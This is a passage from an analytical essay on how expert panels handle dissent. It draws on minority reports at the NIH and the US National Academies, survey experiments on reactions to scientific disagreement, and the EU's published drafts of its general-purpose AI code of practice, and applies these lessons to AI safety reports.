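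From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened panels on disputed medical questions and allowed minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. Dang cites these figures in response to the worry that dissents would multiply.

The low number of dissents is hard to interpret. The right to dissent may have led majorities to accommodate objections early, or members may have felt that dissenting was bad manners. The number also does not show whether the right made the reports more accurate. To find out, someone would have to compare how often later research overturned the conclusions of panels with and without it.

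### Objections to printing a minority view

Readers may give a named minority more weight than its evidence deserves. A printed dissent gets its own pages no matter how many panel members signed it, and journalists have an obvious reason to report it. Organisers can reduce the problem by stating how many members supported each position, which is close to what the Umeå critics ask of the UN panel.

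Even accurate numbers can mislead if the panel does not reflect the field. If the organisers pick one sceptic and one enthusiast for balance, the one-to-one split does not show how many researchers hold each view.

Dang thinks the most pressing objection is that interested parties could exploit dissent. The tobacco industry showed how much a company can gain from doubt about research, and a minority report in an official document would be a good way to spread such doubt. Dang responds that reports should be signed and that more openness about the people involved deters abuse. But Dang concedes that the model may not suit every group, because it works only if special interests have not already captured the community.

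The concession matters for AI because company employees comment on drafts or sit on the panels. A minority statement by a company employee might contain the best technical objection in a document, or it might protect a product. Readers could better judge which is the case if the organisers published members' interests, as the Umeå critics want the UN panel to do.

Keeping dissent out of a report does not stop a powerful party from publishing it elsewhere. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* contrasts a 16-member panel that reaffirmed the dangers of warming with the US Department of Energy's own report, which known climate contrarians drafted without public comments. A dissent inside a respected report may still be more useful to an interested party, since it comes with the panel's name.

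Dang argues that a group whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth is less likely to print fringe views, and that collective discussion helps to separate serious objections from the rest. This makes the choice of members more important than the rule on dissent. Relying on discussion also gives the majority some power to decide which objections count as serious, as does the IPCC's rule on valid minority views.

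Signing a dissent can also be unpleasant. Two of the 13 members of a National Academies panel on US fuel-economy standards rejected a finding that the standards contributed to between 1,300 and 2,600 traffic deaths a year. Evans called one of the dissenters "an environmental zealot" in *Does CAFE Kill?*, remarks that an advocacy group published. An official or a young researcher might stay silent to avoid that sort of attention.

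### Experiments on how readers react

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, used a survey experiment to measure support for environmental policy at different levels of scientific certainty. They found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support. If the result holds for consensus documents, a panel that records dissent could reduce support for action, though the direction of the effect alone doesn't show by how much.

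The related "gateway belief" model might explain how the effect works. In this model, people's impression of how far scientists agree changes their own beliefs and worries, which in turn change their support for public action. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports a large replication in which researchers gave a message about the scientific consensus on climate change to members of a US sample of 6,301 people, selected with quotas to match the national population. The results supported the proposed sequence.

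Researchers cannot tell from surveys alone whether people oppose climate policy because they think scientists disagree, or say that scientists disagree to justify their opposition. In an experiment, researchers control what participants read, so they can see whether a change in perceived consensus comes before a change in participants' own beliefs.

Other researchers have tested the same sequence in reverse. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes experiments in which misinformation about climate change significantly lowered participants' estimates of scientific agreement and, to a lesser extent, their belief that the climate is changing. The effects on worry and support for action were mostly indirect and varied in strength. The second experiment, with 755 participants, was a stronger test than the first.

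*Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports a survey experiment on a nationally representative US sample in which party identity, and especially the politicisation of the science, limited the effect of statements about consensus. A panel that hides its disagreements to look united may therefore gain little among the people it most wants to persuade.

The experiments mostly concern what people think scientists agree on, which is different from how sure scientists are. A range, such as the International AI Safety Report's for the pace of AI progress, can reflect either shared uncertainty or a conflict between confident camps. Readers may forgive shared uncertainty more easily because unanswered questions are normal in research, while conflict may suggest that some experts are incompetent or biased. Aklin and Urpelainen describe their experiment in terms of both certainty and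 dissent, so its main finding doesn't show whether readers minded the uncertainty or the dissent.

### How far the climate results apply to AI

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, so telling people about this consensus corrects a common mistake. Experts don't agree on the most disputed questions about AI, such as the likelihood of losing control of it, and a panel that told the public they did would mislead people. The results may carry over better to narrower claims that AI researchers do share, such as that current systems sometimes produce falsehoods.

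Participants in these experiments were members of the public, while the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports are mainly for governments. Officials may react differently to dissent because they have to defend their decisions later. If a report recorded an objection, a ministry could prepare for it and avoid the embarrassment of first hearing it from a journalist. But officials can also use dissent as an excuse for doing nothing, so it is hard to predict which reaction would be more common.

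The experiments also measure the effect of disagreement in the field, not of recorded dissent. Unlike a statement that "some scientists disagree," a minority statement can give the number of dissenters and their reasons, and the majority can print a reply next to it. Readers given all this information might trust the panel more than those told only that scientists disagree. This would be straightforward to test by randomly assigning readers to versions of the same summary that contain a general disclaimer, an anonymous footnote, or a signed dissent with a reply.

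Support for a policy is a poor measure of a document's success. Some readers should become less sure of a costly policy when they learn that experts are divided over it. A fall in support is a problem only if it goes beyond what the evidence justifies.

Scientific consensus does not necessarily settle debate or create trust. Velasco and colleagues describe how decades of studies led the World Health Organization and others to agree that approved genetically modified crops are no riskier to health than conventional ones. Debate over these crops continues, often about ethics, economics and governance. People can accept a scientific finding and still distrust the companies or governments that act on it.

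Hiding a dispute may also do more damage to trust later. Dang cites Silke Beck and colleagues, who argue that the IPCC's focus on consensus leaves it open to criticism on questions where no consensus exists. Opponents can then present an ordinary disagreement as something the panel covered up. This could plausibly happen to AI panels, whose experts often argue in public, but the experiments above did not test it.

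### Printed dissents at the US National Academies

The National Academies are private US institutions that advise the federal government on science, engineering and medicine. Their committees usually have 10 to 20 volunteer experts. The US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted the Academies' brochures on their procedures in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016).

The brochures address the lowest-common-denominator problem by advising members to strive for consensus, but "not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". They say that an explanation of a disagreement may be more valuable than a unanimous conclusion too limited to be useful.

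The committee should first try to address any disagreement in the body of the report. If that fails, any member may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words that sets out the disputed issues and the arguments for the minority view. The dissent goes in an appendix, and the introduction and table of contents must refer to it.

A dissent in an Academies report may not go beyond the subject of the study, misrepresent the majority or contain other inaccuracies. Outside reviewers read it with the draft, and its author receives their comments but does not have to answer them formally. The chair of the Academies' review committee, rather than the study committee's majority, decides questions about whether its content is appropriate.

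The Academies also screen members for financial conflicts of interest before a committee starts work and while it meets. This gives them some protection against members dissenting on behalf of a company, and Dang's proposal needs this protection. Sponsors cannot suggest changes to a report.

The rule led to a well-known dissent in 2011. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, recommended that US insurers cover eight health services for women, including contraception, at no extra charge. Anthony Lo Sasso, an economist on the committee, disagreed.

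One committee member's dissent is in an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Preventive Services for Women* (2011). It opens with a complaint about the "unacceptably short time frame" for reviewing the evidence. The appendix also contains a response from the chair and the other 14 members, so readers can see that the committee split 15 to 1, who disagreed, and how the majority answered him. A National Academies footnote in the main text describes his comments as being about "much of the study process" and refers readers to the appendix.

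Press coverage featured the dissent prominently. The next day, a Wall Street Journal (2011) summary named Lo Sasso, said he had filed a dissent rather than endorse the report, and gave the page number. This fits the worry that dissents get too much weight, but the reporters were also passing on a relevant fact, since the committee had advised on national rules and one member thought it had not had enough time.

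Lo Sasso's complaint, like Ciarán Seoighe's entries in the interim International AI Safety Report, was largely about how the experts had done their work. Other dissents have been about the substance of a report. A minority statement in the National Academy of Sciences' *Responsible Science* (1992) objected that the committee had not agreed on a definition of scientific misconduct, which undermined one of the report's main aims. The two dissenters on fuel economy disputed the reasoning behind the estimate of traffic deaths. A policymaker can use objections like these to decide which findings to check.

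It is unclear whether the National Academies still recognize the right to dissent in the same form. Their current guidelines for reviewers do not mention it and require all authors to approve the final draft. That requirement does not rule out a right to dissent, since the older guidelines included both, and the current rule on dissent may be in another document.

Under their *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the National Academies keep drafts and review documents confidential even after publishing a report. Readers can see an objection that a member insisted on printing, but not one that the committee accepted, rejected or persuaded the member to drop.

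### Published drafts of the EU's code of practice

The EU took nearly the opposite approach with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, publishing drafts while the work was still going on. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is a set of commitments for companies, not a scientific assessment, but its drafters had to reconcile the views of experts, companies, campaigners and governments on a tight schedule.

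Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in October 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The Internet of Things reposted the announcement of the first version, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the Commission set out the later steps in a provisional timeline.

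| Version | Publication | Opportunity to comment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Mid-November 2024 | Working groups on 18–21 November and a plenary on 22 November |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Written feedback until 15 January 2025, or 27 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Written feedback until 30 March, or 19 days |
| Final code | July 2025 | None listed |

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of EU member states, took part in the working groups and company workshops. The number of comments could have been much higher or lower.

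In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wrote that they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and refinements because they had received feedback on the first draft only shortly before. They published the second draft 27 days after the plenary, which was evidently too little time to reconsider the whole text.

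The chairs had 55 days between the deadline for comments on the second draft and the publication of the third. This time they reorganised the text, and LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the result as a streamlined structure with 18 commitments. The extra weeks probably helped, though the chairs also had an earlier draft to build on. The bottleneck seems to have been the time needed to deal with comments rather than to write them.

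The drafting schedule slipped. The European Commission's announcement, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gave the week of 17 February as the likely date for the third draft, which came out about three weeks later. The final code was expected in May but appeared in July.

Even so, the whole process took about nine months, roughly two more than the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Velasco and colleagues argue that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels provide, and the EU's experience suggests that a yearly report can be fast enough and still include an open comment round. A round like the second one, with 27 days for comments and 55 for revision, takes nearly 12 weeks. The UN panel had too little time for such a round before its first report but has longer before its next. Even 12 weeks may be too long for a brief about a recent incident.

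Not everyone who could read a published draft could comment on it through the official channel. The chairs sent the survey on the second draft to working group participants and plenary observers. Other people could criticise the text publicly, and their criticism might still have reached the chairs.

Participants could also object publicly during drafting. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the four working groups, published its criticism of the third draft. CAIDP (2025) warned that the requirements had moved away from the spirit of the AI Act and that companies would have to disclose little more than contact details. Anyone can check this complaint against the third draft and see whether the chairs changed the passage in the final code, a comparison that readers of the International AI Safety Report cannot make. The published versions do not explain why the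 chairs accepted or rejected a particular objection.
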